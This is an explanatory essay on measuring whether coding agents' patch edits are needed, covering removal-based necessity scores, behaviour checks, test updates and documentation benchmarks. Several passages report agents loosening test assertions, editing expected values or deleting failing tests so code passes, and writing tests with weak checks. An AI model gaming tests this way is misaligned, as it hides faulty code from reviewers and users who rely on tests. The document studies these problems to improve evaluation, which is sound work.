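In one task, from the load-testing tool k6, the agent had to replace two methods, `SetMain` and `RunMain`, with a single new one. The instructions told it to remove `SetMain` and the data that went with it. Opus 4.7 did so and updated the caller. Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left both old ones in place. Leftover code like this passes the tests because the old methods still work, but Sonnet's patch was incomplete because the request included the removal. Whether an agent should clean up old code without such an instruction is a separate question.

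### When the agent can leave the callers alone

Callers need an update only if the new signature breaks their existing calls. An agent can often avoid this by giving the new argument a default value or by keeping the old function as a wrapper that passes old-style calls to the new code. For this reason, *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) recommends treating a difference in parameters as a reason to check each call, not as evidence that the call fails.

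In the web shop case, the user asked for a required argument, presumably so that nobody can forget the currency. A default value would contradict that request, and so would a wrapper that kept the one-argument call working.

The case is harder if the user wrote only "Make format_price support euros." The agent could then make the argument required and update every caller, or make dollars the default and edit only the calls that show euro prices. If it makes the argument required and the shop has thirty callers, Goel and colleagues' removal test would count all thirty updates as needed, although the agent's own design created the need, as it did for the currency library in unit 10. The patch could then score very high on necessity precision because of a decision the user never made. The caller updates should count as needed only if the request called for the new signature.

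The better design depends mainly on who controls the callers. If the function belongs to a published library, most callers are in other people's repositories, where the agent cannot edit them, so it has to keep the old form working. The wrapper is then a necessary edit even though nobody asked for it. The prompt in *Refactoring Runaway* (2026), a study of unneeded refactorings in bug fixes, tells the model not to introduce breaking changes to public interfaces "unless absolutely necessary".

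If every caller is in the same repository, a wrapper is usually clutter. Anthropic suggests prompting its models not to use "backwards-compatibility shims when you can just change the code". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends telling the model to preserve the behaviour that callers rely on, unless the task requires a change, and to avoid unnecessary layers. Updating the callers follows both recommendations, since it preserves what they do without adding a layer.

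Agents can misjudge whether anyone relies on the old form. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests for the same program. One request added three decorators, which are markers written above a function, and specified that two of them should each register a command when used alone. The next request was to let all three work together on one function. The agent, in a fresh conversation, saw that the latest commit had added the decorators and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". Its new code handled the combined form, but a decorator used alone no longer registered anything, and two tests from the earlier request failed. Five other models, including Opus 5.5, passed on their first attempt. Code can have users as soon as it is added, and the earlier request was evidence of what the user wanted.

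A compatibility layer can also be the smaller and safer change. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which removed the `xrange` function. The human developer had added an alias at the top of the file, so the old name worked throughout it. The agent rewrote only the calls inside the one function the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests at the time. Several commits later, another task built on the agent's version failed eight of its ten tests because newer code used the old name. The comparison somewhat favours the developer, since the newer code came from the project's real history and was written with the alias in place, but the agent had still left the old name undefined in the rest of the file.

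Adding an argument with a default value is safe for existing callers only if the default reproduces the old behaviour. In the T-2 repository from *CodePlan*, a function that loads a saved model had always requested a file called `all_in_one.pt`. The seed edit added a `filename` argument with a default of `None` and passed that value on in place of the fixed name. The old calls were still valid and Pyright reported no errors, but they no longer requested the right file. The developers updated the callers as well, and the impact analysis listed them because the signature had changed. In the web shop, a default of "USD" would preserve the output of every old call. A default that read the shop's current setting would repeat the fault in unit 3, which reprints old dollar invoices in euros once the setting changes.

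## Testing whether an edit is needed by taking it out

Impact analysis starts from a change and predicts which other edits it will force. The reverse approach starts from the finished patch, removes one edit, and checks whether the rest still works. Goel and colleagues applied this approach to 7,660 patches by coding agents, which contained more than 56,000 units, and to human developers' patches for the same tasks.

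### Removing one piece at a time

The method comes from delta debugging, a way of finding which part of an input makes a program fail. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* applied it to an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when somebody printed it. The algorithm cuts the input in half and tries each half. If one half still causes the crash, the algorithm discards the other. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces and tries leaving out one piece at a time. It reduced the Mozilla page to a single line.

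Such a result is 1-minimal, meaning that the crash disappears if any one of the remaining pieces is removed, although it may persist if two are removed together. Checking this takes only *n* tests for *n* pieces, whereas finding the smallest selection that still causes the crash (the global minimum) can require testing all 2ⁿ selections.

Goel and colleagues apply the idea to patches, where the property to preserve is passing the tests instead of crashing. Necessity precision, the share of a patch's units that are needed, is 1 exactly when the patch is 1-minimal. The web shop's patch has eight code units, so testing whether each is needed takes eight test runs, whereas searching for the smallest subset that passes the tests could take up to 256.

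### The patches and the procedure

The patches came from 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, all running in GitHub's Copilot CLI agent. The models worked on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real issues in Python projects, and on DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, mostly building whole new features. Goel and colleagues kept only patches that passed their task's tests, 6,728 from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, so the results don't cover extra edits in failed attempts.

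They treated each patch as follows:

1. They replayed the agent's edits on the original files and recorded which step last wrote each line.
2. They split the patch into units, merging any blocks of changes with at most one unchanged line between them.
3. They sorted the units into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and edits that touch only comments or formatting.
4. They reverted one unit, ran the task's tests, put the unit back and moved on to the next.

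A unit counts as needed if removing it makes a test fail, leaves invalid code, or makes the test run hang repeatedly. If a patch consists of a single unit, that unit automatically counts as needed, because removing it returns the repository to its original state.

The main score covers only code units. SWE-bench overwrites the test files with its own versions before grading, so removing an agent's test cannot change the result. With tests and documentation included, the agents' average necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified was 0.472, but that number mostly reflects how many tests a model tends to write, and reviewers may welcome those tests.

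### Large patches, mostly needed code

On SWE-bench Verified, with test files excluded on both sides, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers did. For code units alone the ratio is 0.86, so the median model changed less code than the developers. Before test files are excluded the ratio is 2.33, but it apparently includes the agents' tests and leaves out the developers' test changes, which the benchmark stores separately.

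Goel and colleagues counted a unit of a patch as extra if the tests passed without it, and they also counted all the agents' test edits as extra. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation and 5% were comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, where a typical patch has about six times as many units, 58% of the extra edits were code.

The agents' average necessity precision for code was 0.887 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.864 for the developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no clear difference. The other three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE the agents scored 0.797 and the developers 0.785, a difference too small to distinguish them.

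All these averages are somewhat inflated, because a patch with only one code unit scores 1 whatever that unit contains. Half of the developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified have only one unit, as do 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Among patches with at least two units, the developers averaged 0.729 and the agents about 0.75.

Models that solve about the same number of tasks can differ a great deal in how much unneeded code they add. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4%, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between solve rate and code necessity was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from no relation. Running the same model in a different agent program, such as Claude Code, changed its code necessity score by at most 0.016, so the difference seems to come from the model rather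 than the agent program.

On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks there also tended to leave more code that the tests did not need. Stronger models may pad their work, or they may handle inputs the tests never try. A test-based score can't distinguish these explanations. Goel and colleagues ran a check that could, but only on SWE-bench Verified.

### How the oracle decides the verdict

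A third of the developers' code units on SWE-bench Verified (434 of 1,317) were unneeded according to the tests alone. The average of 0.864 suggests a much lower figure because it weights every patch equally, whatever its size. The high count is more likely due to gaps in the tests than to experienced maintainers writing that much unnecessary code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) explains that SWE-bench runs only the test files changed in the developer's own pull request. It reports that 7.8% of the patches that had passed failed when every test file in the repository was run. A unit exercised only by one of the other test files will therefore look unneeded.

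The behaviour checks can catch such cases by comparing the patch, with and without a unit, against the developer's version. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the scripts for these checks from the issue and the difference that removing the unit makes, without seeing the tests or the developer's patch. As a control, the researchers ran the scripts on 112 units that the tests needed, and the scripts detected a difference every time.

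The results for 3,559 agent units that the tests did not need were:

| What the scripts showed | Share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's version behaves like the full patch | 35.5% | Needed after all |
| The developer's version behaves like the patch without the unit | 44.6% | Unneeded: unrequested behaviour |
| The developer's version behaves like neither | 4.7% | Unneeded |
| Mixed evidence | 3.7% | Unneeded |
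| Removing the unit made no visible difference | 11.5% | Unneeded |

The scripts showed that more than a third of the agents' apparently unneeded units were needed, along with a far larger share of the developers'. Removing a developer's unit changed behaviour in 363 of 432 cases, so those units count as needed. The paper reports that 3% of the developers' code remained unneeded. This appears to be an average over patches, since pooling all units leaves 71 of 1,317 (434 minus 363), or about 5%. By the same pooled count, about 18% of the agents' units remained unneeded.

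For the same patches, the agents' average rose from 0.887 to 0.925 and the developers' from 0.864 to 0.970, so the agents' small lead became a deficit. Among patches with at least two code units, the deficit was 11.0 percentage points. Twelve models now scored significantly below the developers, and none scored above them.

In the second row of the table, "unrequested" means "absent from the developer's patch", and a developer may have left something out through haste. The best evidence on how often a difference from the developer's patch is a mistake comes from Wang and colleagues, whose tool PatchDiff was the model for these checks. They found that 29.6% of the test-passing patches from three earlier coding tools behaved differently from the developer's. They examined 77 of the patches that differed by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Most of the rest were acceptable alternatives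 or cases the issue text did not settle.

One of their incorrect patches passed all the benchmark's tests. It was for SymPy, a mathematics library, where a safety check rejected valid points as having imaginary coordinates whenever a setting called `evaluate` was off. The developer corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever the setting was off, so points with imaginary coordinates also got through.

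Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, by engineers and AI agents, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests required implementation details that the request never mentioned, which would make a unit look needed because it matched the developer's choice. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, which makes real work look unneeded. Developers' own patches from that benchmark scored only 0.48 to 0.50 when Goel and colleagues graded them. SWE-bench Verified has similar faults, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, even though three experts had reviewed each problem. A necessity score should therefore be reported with a developer baseline from the same tests, as Goel and colleagues recommend.

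### Grading the web shop's patch

Eight of the web shop's fourteen units are code: the new signature, the three updated calls, the import, the renamed variable, the guard and the rounding fix. The rest are tests, documentation, dependency files, formatting and the regenerated type stub. The paper's rules count any unrecognised file as code, so strictly the stub would be a ninth code unit, but this count leaves it out because a script generated it and it does not affect how the shop runs.

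The behaviour checks require a developer's version to compare with. Suppose the shop's own developer made the same change by hand, updated all three callers, and added neither a guard nor a rounding fix.

| Code unit | Tests alone | Tests and behaviour checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New signature | Needed | Needed |
| 2. Call in the cart | Needed | Needed |
| 3. Call in the invoice | Needed | Needed |
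| 4. Call in the email | Unneeded: no test runs it | Needed: without it the email stops with an error |
| 5. Import for the invoice | Needed | Needed |
| 12. Renamed variable | Unneeded | Unneeded: no visible difference |
| 13. Guard for a missing price | Unneeded | Unneeded: the developer's version has no guard |
| 14. Rounding fix | Unneeded | Unneeded: the developer's discounts keep the old rounding |
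| **Necessity precision** | **4 of 8 = 0.5** | **5 of 8 = 0.625** |

The behaviour checks distinguish the email call from the rounding fix, which the tests alone cannot do. A script that sends a sample email prints the message with either the full patch or the developer's version, but prints an error when unit 4 is missing.

If the agent had forgotten the email altogether, the patch would have seven code units, four of them needed, and would score 0.57 with the tests alone. The complete patch scores only 0.5, so training on this score would reward the agent for breaking the shop. With behaviour checks, the patch without the email still scores 0.57, but the complete patch scores 0.625 and correctly ranks higher. Neither score directly penalises a missing edit, because both measure only what is in the patch.

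An edit judged "needed" can also be incorrect. Unit 3 can show old dollar invoices in euros, but it counts as needed because the invoice page crashes without some currency there. The behaviour checks never examine it because they cover only units that the tests pass without.

The score depends on which behaviour standard the check uses. If a unit counted as needed whenever removing it changed observable behaviour, whether or not the developer's version shared that behaviour, the guard and the rounding fix would both qualify and the patch would score 7 of 8, or 0.875. An agent could then raise its score by adding more unrequested behaviour, and only code with no observable effect would count against it.

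### Edits that come out only together

The renamed variable in unit 12 is correctly judged unneeded because all its uses sit within one block. If it appeared in three places further apart in the invoice function, the rename would be three units. Reverting any one of them would leave a mix of old and new names and crash the invoice, so all three would count as needed. The patch would then have seven needed units out of ten code units, and its score with the tests alone would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 because the agent made a more intrusive change that nobody requested.

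Goel and colleagues list this among their limitations, since they revert units one at a time. A rename is the simplest case. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a patch that makes two unrelated changes, adjusting how much detail a program logs and switching its default storage type. The switch takes two edits, one to the list of available storage types and one to the name of the default. If either is missing, the program looks for a type that is not on the list and fails to load. If the user had asked only for the logging change, both storage edits would still count as necessary in a removal test. As long as some test checks the logging, the patch would score a perfect 1 with two of its three edits unrequested.

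Delta debugging ran into this kind of problem early on. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe a search for the change that broke a feature of GDB, a widely used debugger, after an update of 178,000 lines. They divided the update into 8,721 pieces, but most combinations of pieces did not form a consistent program, so nearly all the tests were inconclusive. Their method records such runs as a third outcome, "unresolved". Goel and colleagues have no such outcome and count broken code as proof that the removed unit was needed. That is right for the call in `cart.py`, whose removal also causes a crash, but wrong for the rename.

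Grouping the pieces reduced the number of tests in Cleve and Zeller's search from 470 to 289 when they grouped by file and directory, and to 97 when they grouped by function. For a patch, one could count a unit as unneeded if the tests still pass after removing some group of units that includes it. The three rename units would count as unneeded because the shop would still work with all three removed. Removing any group that contains the cart call would lose the euro prices or break the cart. Each unit in a patch of ten belongs to 512 different groups, so this method needs some way to pick out the plausible ones.

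The tool in Jiang and colleagues' study could do some of that. An AI agent sorts a patch into commits, each with one purpose, and a program applies them in order, checking after each that the project's tests still load. If they don't, the tool reorders the commits, then asks the agent to revise them, and as a last resort merges neighbouring ones. It produced a working sequence for all 131 agent-written patches in the trial, while between 20.6% and 37.4% of the sequences from four other methods had at least one broken stage. But its check would not catch a local variable's rename that was split across commits, because Python loads a function without running it, and an undefined name inside causes no error until the function runs. Keeping the rename in `invoice.py` together would therefore depend on the agent's sorting.

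The opposite mistake is to call two units unneeded when the patch needs one of them. Suppose the user had asked for missing prices to appear as blanks, and the agent had put a guard in both `format_price` and the code that calls it. Either guard could be removed safely, but not both. This mistake seems to be rare. Goel and colleagues used tests and behaviour checks to class 2,717 code units as unneeded. When they removed all such units from each patch at once, 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed. They have no similar figure for how often a spread-out edit is wrongly counted as needed, so the published scores may be too high by an unknown amount.

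A unit can also contain both kinds of edit. The guard in unit 13 is separate only because it sits further down the function. If the agent had written it directly below the new currency lookup, the two would form one block, and the guard would count as needed along with the lookup.

### Where the unneeded code comes from, and removing it

Goel and colleagues found that little of the unneeded code written by agents was left over from debugging, such as print statements added to find a bug and never deleted. Before the main experiments, they had predicted that much of it would be. An AI judge labelled the purpose of each step that had written a surviving code unit. On SWE-bench Verified, debugging steps accounted for only 154 of 3,987 unneeded units, while steps in which the agent wrote its intended fix accounted for 83% and later revisions of the fix for 11%. Because most of the extra code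 is part of what the agent considers its solution, telling it to tidy up its experiments would remove little of it.

They then tried three ways of cutting unneeded code without the benchmark's tests, which would not exist in ordinary work. The first was to stop each agent as soon as its own tests passed. In the second, the self-audit, the model or a closely related one reviewed the finished patch and dropped every block it couldn't justify. The third, pruning, removed any code unit that could be taken out without making the agent's own tests or the repository's existing tests fail. Precision here is the share of removed units that were unneeded, judged by the tests and behaviour checks together, and recall is the share of unneeded units that the method removed.

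| | Stop at first pass | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 3,031 | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Precision | – | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Recall | – | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Code necessity, before and after | 0.700 to 0.710 | 0.924 to 0.944 | 0.936 to 0.975 |
| Patches still passing | 97.3% | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Stopping early made almost no difference, because most of the unneeded code was already there when the tests first passed. When asked to defend their code in a self-audit, models kept nearly two thirds of the code the tests didn't need. They dropped 40.5% of the unneeded units that added behaviour absent from the developer's version, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's version and 2.6% of the units the tests needed. So they have some idea of which edits are extras.

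Pruning found about twice as much, but more than half of the code it removed was needed. The 89.1% figure makes pruning look safer than it is, because pruning never removes a patch's last code unit, and 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one. Almost all the failures must be among the other 1,027 patches, so pruning broke roughly a quarter of the patches it could change.

In the web shop, pruning would remove the renamed variable, the guard and the rounding fix. It would also remove the updated email call, since neither the old tests nor the new euro test runs that line, and the shop would stop sending order confirmations. Even so, its precision would be 75% and its recall 100%, both better than the trial averages. A self-audit would probably keep the call, because "the function now requires a currency" is an easy justification to write. It might well keep the rounding fix too, with the justification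 that the old rounding was wrong.

Goel and colleagues also recommend removing units that the tests do not need from agents' recorded work before developers train models on it. This would require behaviour checks as well as tests because, by their own figures, more than a third of the agents' units that the tests did not need did the same thing as the developer's version. If units were removed using tests alone, a model trained on the remaining examples would see callers updated where tests cover them and left unchanged elsewhere.

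### The missing human labels

Nobody has yet shown that reviewers agree with these verdicts. Goel and colleagues tested them against a stand-in that is easier to measure, which is whether a unit lies outside every function that the developer changed. Of 14,591 agent code units, 2,607 were outside. They compared predictors by AUROC, which is 1 if a predictor always ranks an outside unit above an inside one and 0.5 if it is guessing. The removal verdict scored 0.718 and the size of the unit scored 0.478. That is decent evidence that removal beats size as a way to find code a developer would not have written. But only 43% of the units that the removal test flagged were outside the functions the developer changed, and the stand-in misses unrequested code inside those functions. For example, the web shop's guard sits inside `format_price`, which any developer would have had to change, so it would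 count as an inside unit even though nobody asked for it.

Goel and colleagues have prepared a human study but not carried it out. It would cover 80 code units, 20 from developers and 60 from agents. Each annotator would see the issue and the whole patch with one unit highlighted, and would mark that unit as required, over-editing or unsure without knowing who wrote it or what the removal test had found. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have already labelled the units and agreed on 72 of them. Goel and colleagues plan to be the annotators themselves, starting from the AI labels and overriding those they disagree with. They acknowledge that the suggested labels may sway them and that both judges are among the models under study.

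Eighty units would be a small sample even with independent annotators. Herbold and colleagues had four people label every line and estimated that an individual labeller picked the wrong label by accident about 7.9% of the time. Their dataset is much larger, but it consists of Java commits that people wrote before coding agents existed, and it can't be used to determine whether a reviewer would have deleted a particular guard or rounding fix from an agent's patch.

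## Tests and documentation that a change makes necessary

Three units in the web shop's patch don't affect whether the shop runs. Unit 6 updates an old test, unit 7 adds a new one, and unit 8 corrects the reference page. A maintainer would probably still notice if they were missing, because many maintainers expect a change to include up-to-date tests and documentation.

Removing test units and rerunning the tests shows almost nothing about whether the project needs them. On SWE-bench Verified, which overwrites test files before grading, Goel and colleagues found that 99.8% of the agents' test units counted as unneeded. On DeepSWE, which leaves the agents' test files in place, the figure was still 84.5%. This is expected because removing a new test that passes cannot make any other test fail. A benchmark that grades this way gives an agent no credit for keeping the tests up to date and no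 penalty for deleting tests that got in its way.

### Updating a test and loosening it

The shop's old test calls `format_price(19.5)` and checks that the result is "$19.50". After unit 1, that call is an error, so the test fails. The agent can update the test to match the requested behaviour, or it can loosen the test until it accepts whatever the code now does. Both edits change a line in a failing test and make it pass, so they can look alike in a patch.

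An assertion, the line in a test that states what the result must be, should usually change only where the request itself contradicts it. The old test calls `format_price` with one argument and checks that a price of 19.5 dollars reads "$19.50". The user asked for a required currency, which contradicts the one-argument call but not the expected text. The right update therefore adds "USD" to the call and keeps "$19.50".

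Suppose unit 1 mistakenly dropped the final zero. The test would still fail after the agent added the currency, because the function would return "$19.5". The agent could make the test pass by changing the expected text to "$19.5" or by checking only that the result starts with a dollar sign. The request has nothing to do with decimal places, so either edit would loosen the test, and the mistake would reach every customer.

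Whether a change makes a test edit necessary depends on what the request implies, not only on its wording. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a commit to jsoup, a Java library that reads and writes web pages. The commit changed when the library puts an element on its own indented line. A test about nested links then failed because its expected text had the links on one line. The commit message doesn't mention links, but the new layout rule contradicts the old expected text, so the developer was right to change that text.

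A second jsoup test kept passing only because it stripped line breaks before comparing. Shang and colleagues call such a test stale, meaning it still passes but no longer properly checks the behaviour that changed. The developer rewrote it to compare the full layout. The code change did not require this edit, but the edit made the test stricter, so it could not hide a faulty change the way loosening a test can.

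Asking whether the request contradicts the assertion works less well when a test checks how the code works instead of what it returns. Such tests often use mocks, stand-in objects that record how other code calls them. Suppose a shop test checks that `format_price` calls a particular rounding function, and the new currency library (unit 10) does its own rounding. The test fails even though every price is correct. The request doesn't contradict the assertion, so editing the test would look like loosening it. A reviewer should still see the edit, since the agent's choice of library broke the test and the reviewer may prefer a version without the library. This may happen more often with agents, since *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits.

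### How often agents loosen tests

Researchers have seen coding agents edit expected values or delete failing tests instead of fixing the code, but how common this is in ordinary work is much less clear. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) looked for the crudest form, an edit that leaves a test with no assertions. Across 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, they compared those in which an agent took part with those that showed no sign of one.

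Agent-supported pull requests removed every assertion from 0.79% of the existing tests they modified, compared with 0.49% for human pull requests. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and some of the pull requests may only have moved the checks into a helper function. For a typical project, the researchers' statistical model estimated a lower rate for agent-supported pull requests than for human ones. The researchers concluded that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

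The count also misses a lot. It would not include the "$19.5" edit, because that test still has an assertion, though a wrong one. Since the count covers merged pull requests, it would also leave out a loosened test that a reviewer caught and sent back, unless the test was merged anyway.

Agents favor writing new tests over maintaining old ones. Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size within the same project. For every 100 pull requests, about 7 to 10 more of the agent-supported ones added a test, about 5 to 8 fewer modified an existing test, and 1 to 4 fewer deleted one. The gap in deletions was smallest for tests of code that the same pull request changed, which would be consistent with agents deleting tests mainly when the change requires it.

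Part of the reason may be that agents don't find the old tests that need attention. Shang and colleagues gave seven combinations of agent program and model 314 code changes from ten Java projects, and asked them to find the tests that needed editing, decide where new ones were needed, and write them. They used F1 to score the finding step. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. All seven combinations scored between 45.7% and 49.4%, and the average for stale tests was about 36%. The agents mostly ran the test suite and repaired what failed, which doesn't reveal stale tests because they still pass.

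These scores are harsh because they treat the developer's own test edits as the right answer, so an agent that sensibly updated a different test was marked wrong. Developers' test edits also aren't always necessary. While building the benchmark, the researchers discarded about 5,600 commits after running their tests. In roughly half of these, the developer's test edits had no measurable effect on the test results or on how much of the code the tests ran. Human programmers evidently often tidy their tests while changing something else.

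### What makes a new test worth having

Unit 7 checks that `format_price(19.5, "EUR")` gives "€19.50". A useful test of new behaviour should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) uses that criterion. One of its 746 test-writing tasks comes from jCasbin, a Java library for access permissions. A function there used to accept text only if all of it matched a pattern, and it now accepts a match anywhere in the text. The developer's new test includes an expression that the old code rejects because only the end of it matches the pattern. The best agent wrote successful tests for 77.5% of the test-writing tasks. On 509 other tasks, which asked for updates to failing tests, the best score was 74.6%. Success was noticeably lower on the most recent tasks, which the models are less likely to have seen in training.

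The criterion that a test must fail before the change and pass after it is too easy to meet in the web shop. The old `format_price` takes one argument, so any call with two fails on the old code. A test that makes such a call would meet the criterion even if it didn't check the result.

Mutation testing is a stricter check. A program plants a small bug in the code, for example by changing a number, deleting a statement or swapping "less than" for "greater than", and then runs the tests. If a test that used to pass now fails, it has caught the bug. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 bugs in the code that agents wrote for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks and measured how many each set of tests caught.

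| Tests | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|
| The existing tests in the files that the agent edited | 45.6% |
| The tests that the agent added or edited | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own tests for the task | 77.1% |
| The benchmark's tests together with the behaviour checks | 84.7% |

So the agents' tests did much more than lengthen the patch. They even caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, or 22.7% of all the bugs those tests missed. The comparison with the existing tests slightly favors the agents because it leaves out the rest of the repository's test suite. The agents' tests also had the advantage of being written for the code that contained the bugs. Of 387 eligible tasks, the experiment lost 116 that failed the researchers' validity checks, mostly because the test environment did not match the project's.

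Other evidence is less favorable to agents' tests. *SWE Atlas*, the Scale AI benchmark, includes test-writing tasks as well as refactorings. In one, GPT-5.4 tested a function that processes incoming email in paperless-ngx, a document-management program. It used messages the program had already seen and checked that the result was 0, that nothing further had happened and that both messages were still there. Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the function's body with a line that returns 0, and all of these checks still held. The researchers found the same pattern in other failures by the top models, whose tests covered a lot of code but had assertions too weak to detect when it broke.

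Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, found that 80.2% of 86,156 changes that agents made to test files contained weak checks or no explicit ones. Milanese and colleagues found that only 6.4% of the tests agents add have no assertion of their own, compared with 10.6% for developers. Unlike that measure, Banik's includes weak checks and counts changes to test files, some of which contain no test. In Goel and colleagues' data, about a quarter of agents' test units were only imports, helpers or shared set-up. The 80.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how many agent-written tests are useless.

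A new test can also be thorough and still unwanted if it tests something nobody asked for. For example, a test that `format_price(None, "EUR")` returns an empty string would protect the guard in unit 13. In 1,341 patches that contained both test edits and unneeded code, Goel and colleagues found that 37.8% of the test units mentioned names that occur only in the unneeded code. In a simulation of automatic clean-up, the agents' own tests blocked the removal of 617 of 2,717 unneeded code units. A later programmer who finds the guard and its test together will reasonably assume that somebody wanted both. A test should therefore get the same verdict as the code it checks, so if the guard is discretionary, its test is too.

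### What reviewers found missing

A change can pass its tests and still lack the new tests and documentation it needs. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. Its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

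| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed them (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

METR roughly estimates that even the four patches that passed would each have taken a person about 26 minutes to finish. Four patches is a very small sample, the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and the model is nearly two years old. Both projects also have unusually high standards for tests and documentation.

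One of the four shows that a patch can contain both too much and too little. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's function worked, but it checked the type of every argument, which the human version didn't, and the patch added a helper that largely duplicated one already in the project. The patch also lacked adequate tests and proper documentation. It might still have scored respectably on a size-based metric, because the extra code could have offset the missing tests.

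The later METR study, in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches, does not show whether the patches still lacked tests. METR told the maintainers to ignore their usual testing requirements because nobody had prompted the agents to include proper tests. It also deleted leftover debugging files before the review. The maintainers rejected patches because the code did not solve the problem, broke something else, was too wordy, or did not follow the project's standards. They would probably have rejected more if they had also enforced their testing rules.

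The maintainers also rejected about a third of the 47 human patches, all of which the projects had merged. To see how much the verdicts varied, METR had included these patches without identifying them. A project's practice is therefore a noisy standard for judging patches, even when its own maintainers apply it.

Agents probably omit tests less often now. In Goel and colleagues' study, whose models are mostly from 2026, 81.5% of the agents' patches edited a test file. This figure doesn't show whether maintainers would find those tests adequate. The mutation results are the closest evidence on that.

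### Deciding whether documentation needs to change

A test that contradicts the new code will fail, but no such failure flags an outdated page, so an agent has to work out for itself whether a change affects any documentation, and if so where. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents on both this decision and the writing that follows. It has 292 items from open-source projects. Each gives the agent a repository as it stood before the documentation changed, along with either a code change or a report that something is missing from the documentation. The documentation needs an update in 205 items and should be left alone in the other 87.

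The benchmark scores each patch against a list of specific criteria, called a rubric, because comparing an agent's text with what the project's writers wrote would penalise good alternatives. The 205 items have 3,273 criteria in total. Most are requirements that a patch either meets or doesn't, such as stating that a later value takes precedence over an earlier one. Some apply only if the patch does a certain thing. Others are prohibitions, such as not inventing a command, and can only lower the score.

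The score is the number of requirements met, minus the number of prohibitions broken, as a percentage of the requirements that apply. If the patch has a defect serious enough to block it, such as a dangerous instruction, the score can't exceed 60. For example, a patch that meets nine of ten applicable requirements and breaks one prohibition scores 80, or 60 if the requirement it missed was critical.

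AI models wrote the rubrics. One researched the change and drafted the criteria, and a model from a different family challenged them until the two agreed or ran out of turns. Project maintainers independently reviewed 42 items, and the automatic decision on whether documentation was needed matched theirs on 41. The rubrics also covered 90.9% of the criteria the maintainers had listed. But they contained many criteria the maintainers had not listed, and the maintainers disagreed among themselves about what mattered, with some caring about style and others about keeping the text short. That may be one reason the scores are so low.

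The main results come from 117 items that the researchers kept private, of which 82 need an update and 35 don't. For each agent, *D* is the average patch score over the 82 items, counting a missing patch as zero, and *N* is the percentage of the 35 items that the agent correctly left alone. The composite score is the harmonic mean of the two:

C = 2DN / (D + N)

The top agent, Qwen3.8 Max running in OpenCode, had *D* = 34.1 and *N* = 77.1. Its score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 34.1 × 77.1 / (34.1 + 77.1) = 47.3, whereas their ordinary average is 55.6. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't make up for bad decisions of one sort with good decisions of the other. An agent that edited the documentation every time would have *N* = 0 and would score 0, however well it wrote.

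| Agent | Updated when needed | Left alone when not needed | *D* | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 66 of 82 | 27 of 35 | 34.1 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 of 82 | 17 of 35 | 44.1 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 of 82 | 30 of 35 | 27.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79 of 82 | 10 of 35 | 42.0 | 34.0 |

GPT-5.5 wrote the second-best documentation of the seven agents tested but came last because it usually wrote documentation even when a change needed none. The benchmark probably understates how much this matters in practice, since Liu and colleagues estimate that about six routine code changes need no documentation for every one that does. At its benchmark rates, GPT-5.5 would make about one needed update and four unneeded ones for every seven routine changes. This is a rough calculation because the 35 items may be more likely than routine changes to prompt unneeded updates.

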